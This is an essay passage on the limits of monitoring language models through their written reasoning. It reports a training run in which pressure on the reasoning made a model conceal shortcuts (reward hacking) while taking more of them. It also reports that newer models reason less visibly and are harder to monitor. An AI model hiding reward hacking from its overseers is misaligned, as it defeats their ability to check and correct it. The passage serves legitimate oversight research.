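Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This doesn't remove the need for separate tools, because training that rewards or penalises the reasoning can change the text without changing the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any released model, in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end, according to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

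Over the same run, words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took about four times as many as before without mentioning them. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, the frequency of such words stayed about the same, so the pressure on the reasoning probably led the model to mention shortcuts less.

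Flint and Christiano predicted this effect for explanations scored on how they look, though here the pressure discouraged an unwelcome admission rather than rewarding a plausible theory. Similarly, if astronomers marked a network down for every mention of circles, it might write about forces while still adding up circles.

Written reasoning may also show less of what models do than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

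### A network that has read Newton

Today's language models, unlike Flint's network, were trained on texts that explain Newton's laws. If one of them states the law of gravity after being given some orbits, it may simply be repeating a textbook. Being able to state the law also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The three models that Vafa and colleagues tested in 2025 mostly failed to apply it to unlabelled forces. A language model trained only on texts from before 1687 and connected to a network that predicts planetary motion would be closer to Flint's story. It would have to express the law using Kepler's ellipses and ordinary words such as "pull" and "distance".

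The other difference is that language models can write out a discovery for others to check. A model can propose a formula, write a program that calculates orbits with it, compare the results with the record and try again. People can then test the formula on new planets without looking at the model's weights. If the forecasts come from running the program, people can also read the code to see which law produces them. How the model arrived at the formula may remain unknown, but the forecasts no longer depend on it. If the model instead forecasts the positions directly, its program is only another description of what the network does, and the astronomers again have to find out whether that description is accurate.
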